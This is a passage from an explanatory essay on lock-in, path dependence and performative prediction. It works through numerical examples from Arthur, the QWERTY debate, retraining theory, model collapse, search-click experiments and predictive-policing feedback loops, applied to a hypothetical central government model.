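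The model also appears in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for users. Half the users have a natural preference for A and half for B. Each of them buys when an old machine wears out, picks whichever technology pays more at that moment, and keeps it. Nobody can predict the order in which they arrive. With invented numbers, the payoffs could be:

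| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A | 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A) | 6 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B) |
| Users who prefer B | 6 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A) | 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B) |

Write a and b for the numbers who have already adopted A and B. A user who prefers B will choose A if

6 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, which means 0.1(a − b) > 4, or a − b > 40.

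So these users switch to A once it leads by more than 40 adopters. In general, the lead must exceed the strength of their preference divided by the gain from each earlier adopter.

Until one technology leads by more than 40, all users follow their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability. It always passes 40 in one direction eventually, on average after 41², or 1,681, adopters. If A gets there first, everyone chooses A from then on and its lead keeps growing. At a lead of 41, a subsidy of 0.2 for B would bring back the users who prefer it. At a lead of 200, those users get 16 more from A than from B, so the subsidy would have to be larger than 16.

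The two technologies can have unequal chances of winning. If B's users prefer it by only 2 units, A wins as soon as it leads by 21, while B still has to lead by 41. A's chance of winning is then 41/(21 + 41), or about 66 percent. B is less likely to win because its users prefer it less strongly, but it still wins about 34 percent of the time.

In these examples both technologies improve at the same rate. If the rates differ, a group can get stuck with the worse technology even when all users are alike and chance plays no part. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* discusses an example of Arthur's in which the first user gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B is better once more than 30 people use it. Gains of 0.1 per adopter for A and 0.3 for B fit this description. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next. After 100 adoptions A gives each user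 20, whereas B would have given 34 if the same people had chosen it. But B still has no users, so the next person must choose between 20 from A and 4 from B.

Reinforcement can also stop early. Arthur notes that if the gains from adoption level off, the two technologies can share the market. In the first example, if adopters after the thirtieth added nothing, A could gain at most 3 units, which would never outweigh a preference of 4. The gains from adding data to a central model often shrink too. The first thousand records of a disease usually improve a model more than the thousand that follow the first million. A larger pool of data may therefore give a system less of a lasting lead than its size suggests, at least for common cases.

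Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Users then move to whichever option has been adopted less, and the market reaches the same outcome regardless of early events. The same kind of loop operates when the surplus of welders sends students back to other courses.

### What would reinforce a central model

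Pierson takes four sources of reinforcement from Arthur: fixed costs, learning, coordination with other users, and expectations. All four would apply to a central model.

A national data system has high fixed costs, because the state has to link registers, clean records and build data centres before it gets any benefit. Once the system is built, the new spending that an alternative would need keeps the government from switching. People often attribute this to the "sunk cost" of the existing system, but Pierson objects to the term because economists use it for past spending that should not affect present choices. Suppose a system cost 5 billion to build and yields 1 billion a year, while a rival would yield 1.1 billion a year but cost 3 billion to build. The switch would take 30 years to pay for itself, so the government has good reason to stay, even if it regrets the original choice.

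Learning also makes the model harder to replace. Caseworkers find out which of its warnings to take seriously, and technicians learn where its data are unreliable. A new system would make some of this knowledge worthless. It would also seem worse than it is at first, because its users would still be beginners.

A system becomes more useful to each organisation as more organisations fit their work to it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a company if more of the connecting lines use it. The categories in a national database work similarly. If insurers, schools and other hospitals record disability on the model's scale of one to five, a hospital that uses a finer scale has to translate every record it sends them. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting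 capital equipment.

Laws can strengthen this effect. Suppose parliament grants a home visit to every pensioner whose risk score exceeds 70. The score is then part of the law, so a better model with a different scale can't simply replace the old one. Either parliament has to amend the law, or the new model has to reproduce the old scores, including their errors.

Expectations can matter before any of these costs exist. If a college and a software company both expect the government's system to become universal, the college will train students to use it and the company will build products for it. Both decisions make universal adoption more likely. Arthur found that even rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

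These forces help keep the system in place without necessarily locking in any of its decisions. A government might be unable to do without its model and still get different advice from it every month. Policies become locked in only if the advice feeds back into the data or into people's behaviour.

### Why politics may reinforce more strongly

Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to self-reinforcement. Political action usually works only if many people join in, so people back the side they expect to win. Institutions bind even those who dislike them. An unhappy taxpayer can't switch to another tax authority the way a bank customer can switch banks. People who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. For example, the agency that runs a central model might also get to decide who may inspect it. Political results are also hard to judge, because politics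 has no measure as simple as profit and many causes lie between a decision and its result. Where the evidence is unclear, people rely on what they already believe, and they tend to filter out information that doesn't fit.

He also argues that a bad path is harder to leave in politics than in a market. Public bodies rarely face rivals that could take their customers, and their mistakes are hard to trace, so they learn from them slowly. Politicians also have short time horizons. When an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, he declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" that would arise in 2010. Suppose the rival data system yielded 1.5 billion a year instead of 1.1 billion. It would repay its cost in six years, but a minister who faces an election in four would pay the cost and leave the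 gain to a successor.

Many political rules are also deliberately made hard to change. The people who write them want to bind rivals who may soon hold power, or to make a promise that others can trust. Pierson mentions the unanimity requirements in the European Union and the large majorities needed to amend the US Constitution. A law that protected a central model from political interference might be well intended and still make the model hard to remove.

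The argument is more convincing than Pierson's evidence for it. He cites a study by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of 58 voluntary associations that had each enrolled at least 1 percent of Americans, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. That is impressive persistence, though 30 of the 40 had dropped below the threshold. An association can also last because people keep finding it useful, so we can't tell from the study how much of the persistence came from self-reinforcement.

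Governments can also escape in a way that markets can't, by ordering everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system, which individual shops and factories would have found very difficult to arrange. He warns against making too much of this, since the main problem was coordination and the cost of switching was fairly low. Replacing a central model would take both coordination and a lot of money.

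Opposition can also grow as a system spreads. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two accounts of gradual AI risk for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would hold it back. A central model that refused benefits to many people would give them a shared reason to organise against it. Whether their opposition stops the system depends on whether they can still find out what it did and vote for someone who would change it.

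### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that arranging the keys alphabetically made his typewriter jam, so he rearranged them. The Remington factory made about 1,000 machines with the new layout. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. Later typewriters no longer had the jamming problem, but they kept the layout. In 1932 August Dvorak introduced a layout he had designed for speed.

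The economic historian Paul David made the story of the QWERTY keyboard famous in 1985. In his account, as Liebowitz and Margolis report it, QWERTY is much worse than Dvorak's layout, and a typist who switches recovers the cost of retraining within ten days. Typists still don't switch because Dvorak machines are hard to find, and the machines stay scarce because nobody learns to use them. David blamed "decentralized decision making" for holding the industry to the wrong standard.

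The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the central fact in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Dvorak himself apparently had a supervisory role in one of the studies that favoured his keyboard, a 1944 US Navy test. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, he retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. When he then trained them further alongside an equally able group practising on QWERTY, the Dvorak group showed no advantage.

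Dvorak's supporters haven't accepted this. They accuse the two economists of having an agenda and question Strong's part in the test, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Three ergonomic studies that the economists cite did find Dvorak faster, but only by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. For someone who types two hours a day, a gain of 5 percent saves about six minutes. At that rate, it would take about a thousand working days, or four years, to make up for 100 hours of retraining.

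Computers have since removed the obstacle that David described. Anyone can now change the layout in a computer's settings, but few people do, which suggests that switching brings little gain, although habit and shared keyboards matter too. QWERTY is therefore a good example of an early choice that persisted, since nobody would choose this order of letters today for its own sake, but not of one that did much harm.

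Liebowitz and Margolis also examine video recorders. Sony's Betamax, which people often call the better format, lost its early lead to VHS because many buyers wanted longer recordings. Sony started selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but its first cassettes held only one hour. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was ahead.

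They argue that, in theory, bad lock-ins should be rare in markets because the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidising its first users. In the example where the first user gets 10 from A and 4 from B, B's owner would have to pay the first user slightly more than 6, the next slightly more than 5.7, and so on. After 20 users, B would match A without subsidies, which would have cost a little over 63 in total. The owner could recover that money from later users, for whom B is worth much more.

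This remedy requires someone who owns the alternative, knows it is better, and can sell it. A company with a better welfare model can't sell it to claimants one at a time, because the only buyer is the government that runs the existing model. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) say that claims of lock-in to inferior options have no empirical support in private markets, but that outside markets "less is known".

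### When is a lock-in harmful?

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, the starting point matters but does no harm, as when someone parts his hair on the left all his life because he happened to do so as a boy. In the second, a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people pass up a better option that they could recognise and reach, so only this kind is a mistake that somebody could have corrected.

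A national database could fit any of the three. If a government picks one of two equally good formats by chance, the format may last for decades without doing harm. If a supplier unexpectedly goes bankrupt years later, the choice was unlucky. But if the rival system would repay its cost in six years, and ministers know this but do nothing, the country has a problem it could fix.

Pierson thinks this standard is too narrow for a historian, who may want to explain why countries took different paths even if nobody could have improved on them. He's right about explanation, but a critic who wants a government to act needs the stricter standard. Under that standard, an old and clumsy system may still be the best choice available once the cost of replacing it is included.

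However, the second degree can excuse too much. It applies when nobody knew better, and a central model could be the reason nobody knew. A ministry that closed its textile courses without a cheap trial, for example, would be partly to blame for its ignorance. But Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which trying a technology also reveals how good it is. A central planner in this model takes into account what everyone learns from each trial, so it might avoid a lock-in that separate users would fall into.

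To call an outcome a harmful lock-in, a critic therefore has to show that a specific alternative would serve people better. The benefit must outweigh all the expense, retraining and disruption of switching, and decision-makers must have known about it or been able to discover it with reasonable effort. The critic also has to identify what keeps people on the current system, because they may simply prefer it. A system's age, universal use or accidental origin is not enough to show harmful lock-in.

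Critics can apply the same test to a past choice that is now too expensive to reverse, but they have to use the costs and information of that time. Arthur thinks most real cases begin with a sensible decision, and the trouble comes when conditions change after everyone has adapted to it. His example is Britain's narrow railway gauge. A central model that suited a country well in its first year could become a problem in the same way.

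### Permanent or only very long

A harmful lock-in also does more damage the longer it lasts, and some states that look permanent are not. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, separate the two cases in a model of users who follow competing channels, such as news channels on YouTube. In each period, the chance that a user engages with a channel is

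α × (support among the user's contacts) + β × (the channel's share of all engagement) + γ × (the channel's quality).

The first two terms refer to the previous period, and some contacts count more than others. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

Suppose quality has no weight (γ = 0) and the other two weights are positive. Once everyone follows only channel 1, the chance of engaging with it is α + β = 1 and the chance for any other channel is 0, so nobody ever leaves and the lock-in is permanent. The system is certain to end in such a monopoly if influence can travel from any user to any other. Every channel that starts with at least one supporter has some chance of winning.

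If quality has even a tiny weight, and every channel's quality lies strictly between 0 and 1, no monopoly is permanent. Suppose there are 20 users and three channels with qualities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and γ is 0.001. If the best channel has a monopoly, the chance that at least one user leaves it in a given period is about 2 percent, so the perfect monopoly lasts about 50 periods on average. With γ at 0.0001, it lasts about 500. A change of leader usually takes much longer than the loss of one user. Physicists call long-lasting but temporary states like these monopolies metastable.

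In simulations with 500 users and five channels, Ravazzi and colleagues found that popularity followed quality when γ was 0.8, but a worse channel sometimes became very popular when γ was 0.1. Someone who watched only part of a run with γ at 0.1 could easily conclude that a temporary leader was permanent, or that it was the best channel.

The researchers also looked at the weekly views of 21 French news channels on YouTube from June 2020 to July 2023. Most channels' average shares stabilized, although two showed a trend. This fits their model, but it's a weak test, because loyal audiences could produce stable averages without any feedback from popularity.

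A little exploration also removes permanent lock-in from the model. Suppose the platform bases most of its promotion on popularity but splits a small fraction, η, equally among all channels. Even if quality has no weight, a channel with no followers now has some chance of being seen. With 20 users, three channels, β at 0.5 and η at 0.02, at least one user tries a channel outside the monopoly in about one period out of eight. So the monopoly can always break up, and this tends to happen sooner when η is larger. For the best channel to win, users also have to respond to quality, just as a ministry that runs trials has to act on the results.

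A little exploration works so well here because only the previous period counts. A channel that has led for a thousand periods is no harder to displace than one that has led for ten. In the urn, every past draw counts. Suppose a coin toss decides the colour of the new ball in one draw out of ten, and the square rule decides the other nine. The losing colour keeps appearing, but the urn still settles with about 95 percent of one colour, and early luck still decides which. A central model would be closer to the urn if each year added more laws, habits and equipment that depended on it. Occasional trials would then keep alternatives in use but might not dislodge the leader.

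## What happens when a model is retrained on a world it has influenced?

In an urn model, every added ball stays in the urn, so chance in the early draws has a permanent effect. A ministry that refits its model each year to only the latest records drops the oldest mistakes from its data, but those records come from a society that the previous model influenced. Whether an early mistake survives depends largely on how strongly people respond to predictions. Researchers have worked out much of the mathematics since 2020.

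### A loan that helps to cause its own default

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) begins with a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default. Suppose she would have a 10 percent chance of defaulting at an ordinary interest rate, but the bank estimates 20 percent and charges her more to cover the risk. The higher payments strain her budget and raise her chance of default to 20 percent. If the bank treats a thousand similar people this way, about 200 of them default, and its records match the estimate.

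Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One flags patients who are likely to return soon after discharge, so staff follow up with them and some stay well. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. A hospital that judged the models only by whether their predictions came true would prefer the second.

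The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change what it forecast. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose a published poll affects an election, but a small change in the poll changes the vote only slightly. If publishing a poll of 0 percent would lead to a result of 20 percent, and publishing a poll of 100 percent would lead to a result of 90 percent, then there must be some figure in between that would match the result if published. That figure can still differ from what the result would have been without a poll.

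### Stable and optimal models

The modern theory replaces the single forecast with a model that makes a separate prediction for each person. Its central concept is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using each possible model θ, as it did for the navigation app's traffic. As with the app, a stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data its own use produces. An optimal model has the lowest error when we judge each model on the data that its own use would produce.

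Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias shifts with the prediction. Borrowers can stand in for the coin. Half of a bank's applicants live in the north of a city and half in the south. Without any predictions, 70 percent of northerners and 30 percent of southerners would repay, which is a base effect of 0.2 on either side of one half. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and it predicts a repayment rate of 0.5 + θ in the north and 0.5 − θ in the south. The feedback is also 0.2, so the true rate in the north is

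0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ

and the rate in the south is its mirror image.

A bank that starts with θ = 0 observes rates of 70 and 30 percent and sets θ to 0.2. This pushes the rates to 74 and 26 percent, so the next θ is 0.24. The one after that is 0.248, and the sequence approaches the stable value

0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

The bank now predicts that 75 percent of northerners and 25 percent of southerners will repay, and both predictions are correct. The bank itself caused a fifth of the difference between the districts, but it can't separate that part from the rest using its latest records.

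The optimal model is further out, at

0.2 / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.33.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Predicted repayment, north | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual repayment, north | 75% | 76.7% |
| Predicted repayment, south | 25% | 16.7% |
| Actual repayment, south | 25% | 23.3% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between north and south, and its predictions are off by almost seven percentage points for both groups. If borrowers had kept repaying as they did under the stable model, these predictions would have raised the error to 0.1944. But northerners respond to the predictions by becoming more reliable, and southerners by becoming less so. This makes each group easier to predict, and the error falls to 0.1833.

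Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well. A predictor can learn how people behave, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An official whose bonus depended on a central model's accuracy would have a reason to steer, even without wishing to harm anyone. The southerners, 30 percent of whom would repay if the bank made no predictions, do worst under the optimal model, which is optimal only in the sense that it minimises prediction error.

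If plain retraining settles at all, it settles on the stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data the operator receives never give it a reason to change the model. The bank can check whether a model is stable with the records it already has, but to check whether the model is optimal, it would have to know how borrowers would behave under models it has never used.

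### When the starting model stops mattering

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to one stable model, whatever the starting model was, if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness.

Sensitivity measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss, which is the formula for the model's error. Strong convexity measures how sharply, at minimum, the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best fit. If the curve is sharp, a small change in the data barely moves the best fit, but if it is shallow, the same change can move it a long way. Smoothness limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the model changes a little.

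Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity. In the loan example this factor is 0.2. If the bank had started from the false belief that southerners were the better risk, with θ at −0.3, θ would be 0.14 after one round, 0.228 after two, and 0.2456 after three.

Under this condition, the outcome doesn't depend on where the model started. Two countries with opposite prejudices in their historical records could install the same system and, if their people responded in the same way, end up with the same model. The result would still be distorted, since 0.25 is more than the 0.2 that would hold without predictions, but the distortion would come from the feedback, not the history. This is a serious objection to the simplest lock-in argument, that a central model preserves whatever prejudice it started with.

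The proof assumes that the distribution map never changes, so the same model must produce the same data whenever someone uses it. A bank that gave up its model would see repayment return to 70 and 30 percent. But a ministry that had closed its textile courses couldn't get its old data back by reinstalling its old model, because the teachers would have gone. So the theorem leaves out the laws, skills and equipment that accumulate around a system. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, later work by Brown and colleagues covers worlds that change gradually in response to a model, but it also needs a limit on how strongly they respond.

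Perdomo and colleagues add that if the loss meets certain conditions and the data respond only weakly to the model, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. Simple retraining therefore brings the bank near the lowest error it could reach. This does little to help the southerners, because the stable and optimal models both lower their repayment rate.

### When people's response jumps

Above the threshold, retraining may never settle, which is a nuisance but the opposite of lock-in. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an app publishes the chance of a jam on one road. If the forecast is 50 percent or more, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If it is lower, they all come and the road jams. An app that retrains each night on that day's traffic will forecast 100 percent, then 0, then 100 again, and no forecast is stable.

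When a higher prediction leads to a better outcome, the model's first prediction can determine which outcome persists. Suppose employers visit a college only when the ministry's model predicts that at least half its graduates will find work. With visits, 70 percent find work, and without them, 30 percent do. If the model first predicts 60 percent, employers visit, and the retrained model predicts 70 percent from then on. If it first predicts 40 percent, employers stay away, and the retrained model predicts 30 percent from then on. In both cases the predictions are accurate every year after retraining, so they give the ministry no reason to suspect that the other outcome was possible.

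Cutoffs like this one are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. A government could remove some of these jumps by responding gradually, for example by sending more recruiters as a college's score rises instead of sending all of them once it reaches 50 percent.

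Farina and Perdomo also prove that an operator who picks at random from several models can achieve a form of stability however people respond. The traffic app could forecast 49 percent on half the days and 51 percent on the other half. The road would jam on half the days, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on that record. Common training methods, such as adjusting a model a little after each new observation, produce a series of models, and picking at random from the whole series is stable in this sense. This helps explain why feedback doesn't usually send such systems out of control. But stability is a low standard for a society, and both college forecasts meet it.

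### Hardt's stable signal

In July 2026 Moritz Hardt, one of the founders of this field, published the strongest reply so far to the fear of runaway loops. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes depend at least slightly on something the model doesn't influence, which he calls a stable signal. The time people spend on a video, for example, depends partly on how good it is and partly on how prominently the platform displays it. In his basic case, retraining follows the rule

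new model = (a × stable signal + b × old model) / (1 + d).

Here a is the strength of the signal and b is the strength of the feedback. The operator chooses d, a penalty on large predictions. Programmers normally use such penalties to keep a model from fitting noise, but this one also weakens the feedback. The loan example follows the same rule, with b = 0.2 and no penalty.

If feedback is positive and b is less than 1 + d, the model settles at

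a / (1 + d − b) × stable signal.

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0, this is 1/0.5, or twice the signal. It is also 1/0.5 with much stronger feedback (b = 1.5) and a penalty of d = 1. The table shows both cases for a signal of 1, with the model starting at 0 and at 10.

| Round | b = 0.5, d = 0, from 0 | b = 0.5, d = 0, from 10 | b = 1.5, d = 1, from 0 | b = 1.5, d = 1, from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
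| 1 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 0.88 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.00 | 1.16 | 5.38 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.89 | 2.45 |
| Long run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the penalty, feedback of 1.5 would cause the runaway that critics fear, and the model's starting value would determine its direction. A model that started at 0 would move to 1, then 2.5, then 4.75, while one that started at −3 would move to −3.5, then −4.25, then −5.38. With the penalty, the starting value makes no difference in the long run.

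An operator who needs only the order of the predictions, such as one running a search engine, can instead rescale the model to a fixed size after every round. Hardt proves that the model then turns towards the signal however strong the positive feedback is, unless it starts pointing exactly the opposite way. He says that if a click depends 90 percent on a platform's ranking and 10 percent on an item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality.

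Recovering from a bad start can take a long time. With those weights, each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 99 percent of the initial error takes 44 rounds. A platform that retrains every week does this within a year, but a ministry that retrains once a year needs 44 years, which is most of a working life.

Hardt stresses that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. Wrong numbers do little harm when a platform lists videos. They matter more for the law that grants pensioners home visits above a risk score of 70, because someone whose true score is 40 might get 80.

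Hardt also shows how an operator could measure the feedback using three successive models. In the first column of the table, the model moves from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. The second change is half the first, so b is 0.5, which implies that the signal is 1. The method works only if the signal and the feedback stay the same throughout, which is reasonable for a website over a fortnight but much less so for a country over three years.

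### Unequal feedback and doubtful signals

The ranking is sure to stay correct only if feedback affects everyone equally. Without a penalty, a person or group with signal s and feedback b ends up with a score of s / (1 − b). For example, two equally good colleges might each have a signal of 1. Employers near the first mostly ignore the ministry's scores, so its b is 0.2 and its final score is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Employers near the second follow the scores closely, so its b is 0.8 and its final score is 1/0.2 = 5. Even if the first college were twice as good as the second, its final score would be only 2.5, and it would still rank lower.

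A penalty of 1 would put the colleges back in the right order, with predictions of 1.11 for the better one and 0.83 for the other. But both predictions would then be half the true outcomes, so a ministry that judged its model by accuracy would be tempted to remove the penalty. The starting model still doesn't matter in this example. The distortion arises because some people depend on the system more than others. In a real country these might be the people who can't afford private schools or doctors.

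Some things may have no stable signal. People value a fashionable neighbourhood or a prestigious accent, for example, largely because other people do. If a is zero and b is less than 1 + d, the model fades until it predicts no differences. But if the operator rescales it after every round, its direction never changes, so the initial ranking remains. The model of news channels by Ravazzi and colleagues had the same weakness when quality carried no weight.

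A signal can be stable, meaning that the model didn't cause it, and still be unjust. Suppose a government has underfunded the schools in one region for fifty years, and the graduation rate there is 10 percentage points lower as a result. That gap existed before the model, so it belongs to the signal. A model retrained with feedback of 0.5 will learn the gap and double it to 20 points. More data wouldn't prevent this, because it would only make the estimate of the original gap more precise.

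Hardt's argument is hardest to defend when the signal slowly moves towards the model's predictions. He assumes that any change in the signal is unrelated to the model. Suppose a college's quality merits a score of 70, but the first model gives it 40. Each year the new score is halfway between the old score and the college's quality, while the quality moves a tenth of the way towards the old score because good teachers and applicants follow the rankings. Both settle at 65. If the first model had given the college 100, both would have settled at 75. The first score has a permanent effect, even though the feedback on quality is weak and the model ends up accurate.

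His results also hold only if every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. This condition fails when a bank refuses to lend to a whole group, because the bank never learns who would have repaid.

### Model collapse

Chatbot companies face a version of this loop, because the web now contains a lot of text that earlier chatbots wrote. Some researchers fear model collapse, in which models that learn from machine-written text gradually lose the rarer parts of human language. Suppose a model uses a certain word once in 1,000 sentences, and the next model learns from 1,000 of those sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that the word doesn't appear in them, and if it doesn't, later models that learn only from one another can't recover it.

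Human text prevents this by acting as a stable signal. If each round of training uses 10 percent fresh human text and 90 percent text from the latest model, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth per round, according to Hardt's calculation for very large datasets. Companies can also keep their original human text in the training data, which other researchers have found to stabilise training. But if they keep all the machine-written text as well, the gap closes very slowly. When a tenth of each addition to the data is human text, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

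A company can keep training its chatbot on books written before chatbots existed. A government could also keep using its old records, but they would become less and less informative about the present, and all its new records would come from a society that the central model was guiding.

### How strong is the feedback in practice?

The best measurements come from search engines. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before users saw them. Over five months from September 2023, they collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 participants, almost all of them on Google. Google's first result had a click rate of 43 percent in its usual place, 24 percent one place lower and about 16 percent two places lower. On pages with shopping boxes, a result that moved down one place and also competed with advertisements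 and boxes lost 66 percent of its clicks.

Whichever result the extension put at the top got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results only by clicks would therefore keep whatever order it started with. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tried are close to performatively stable. Quality still had some influence on clicks. Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice did there.

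The experiment can't show which of them would win, because nobody retrained the search engine on the altered clicks. The researchers had also approached the participants personally, and a click matters much less to a person than a choice of college or treatment. The effect seems to be smaller for advertisements. A study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, cited as an example in *Performative Power* (2022), found that an advertisement in the first slot gets about 21 percent more clicks than one in the second.

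The strength of feedback also depends on the predictor's reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a traffic app with millions of users can shift traffic, and that a competitor would weaken its influence. In one simple market model, two firms with identical services cannot steer their users, because anyone can switch. A central model would have no competitor, so its influence might be stronger than a search engine's, at least where officials act on its predictions.

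From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each student's chance of graduating on time and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. If the warnings worked, schools would help the students it flagged, and more of them would graduate than it had predicted. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested for this effect with almost a decade of data. They found that the system ranked students accurately by risk. It may also have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. Farina and Perdomo later cited the study as evidence of a jump in graduation at the risk cutoff, which is a stronger claim than the one in the study's summary.

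*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no rules for acting on the scores, which may explain why the effect was so weak. The search experiment changed what people saw first, whereas a Wisconsin teacher received a score and had to decide how to use it. Feedback from a central model is therefore likely to be strong where the model sets a default, a ranking or a budget, and weak where it only informs someone who is busy.

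Wisconsin also offers an example of a stable signal in public life. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in such a segregated state, data on whole schools or districts identify likely dropouts as reliably as individual scores do. In the study's 2025 version, Perdomo and colleagues question whether individual predictions add much where inequality drives the outcome. A model retrained every year would keep finding the same disadvantaged schools. It couldn't have learned what would help them, because the state kept no systematic record of what schools did after seeing the scores.

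## What happens when the system decides which facts get recorded?

A bank that refuses an applicant it considers risky never finds out whether she would have repaid. If it instead lends to her at a higher interest rate, it may change how she behaves, but it still finds out whether she repays. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish loops in which a decision changes an outcome from loops in which it determines which outcomes enter the data, as when a lender's records hold only the loans it approved. This selective recording can mislead a model even if its predictions never change anyone's behaviour.

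When the system decides which facts get recorded, some mistakes also become much harder to correct than others. Suppose a bank breaks even on a group if 90 percent of its members repay. The bank believes that 95 percent of taxi drivers and 80 percent of musicians would repay, but the true figures are 80 percent for drivers and 95 percent for musicians. The bank lends to drivers, loses money, and soon corrects its estimate for them. Because it lends to no musicians, it never gets the repayment records that would show its estimate for them is too low.

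### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Police departments have the same problem with offences that officers record only where they patrol. Suppose a city's northern and southern districts have equal crime, but the files hold 60 offences from the north and 40 from the south, perhaps because the police station used to be in the north. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to past records, and a patrol is equally likely to find an offence in either district, the north gets 60 percent of the patrols and, on average, 60 percent of the new records. The expected split is still 60 to 40 after ten thousand more recorded offences. The model correctly predicts where officers will record crime, so the new records give the department no reason to suspect that the districts have equal crime.

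*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows that this process is a Pólya urn, with offences in place of balls. Luck can move the split in any one city, but it moves it less when there are more old records. The south has about a 2 percent chance of ending up with more than half the patrols when 60 and 40 offences are on file, and about a 25 percent chance when 6 and 4 are. A large archive therefore makes the old split more durable, even though it is no better evidence of where crime happens.

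If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with the most records, the north gets them all. Once patrols have found another 900 offences there, the south's 40 make up only 4 percent of the total. If the model uses only the past year's data, the south disappears from it, and the department can no longer tell whether the south is safe or just unpatrolled.

### When one district has slightly more crime

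Ensign and colleagues proved that the seemingly safer rule of dividing patrols in proportion to recorded crime also fails if the true crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding an offence in the north and an 11 percent chance in the south. Patrols that matched the crime rates would spend about 52 percent of their time in the south. Under the proportional rule, the south gets all of the patrols in the long run, regardless of the initial records.

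This happens because the higher crime rate counts again in every round. The south's share of new records is

(south's patrols × 0.11) / (south's patrols × 0.11 + north's patrols × 0.10).

If patrols start evenly divided, the south produces 52.4 percent of the first year's records. If each year's split of patrols then matches the previous year's split of records, the south gets 52.4 percent of the patrols in the second year and produces 54.8 percent of the records. Its share of patrols reaches 72 percent after 10 years and 90 percent after 23.

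A department that keeps all its records drifts far more slowly. If each district starts with 50 offences and we ignore chance, the south's share reaches 60 percent after about 7,000 more records, but 90 percent only after more than a trillion. Such a city would never get near the endpoint the theorem describes. Discarding old data helps remove the effects of early mistakes from a retrained model, but here it speeds up the drift.

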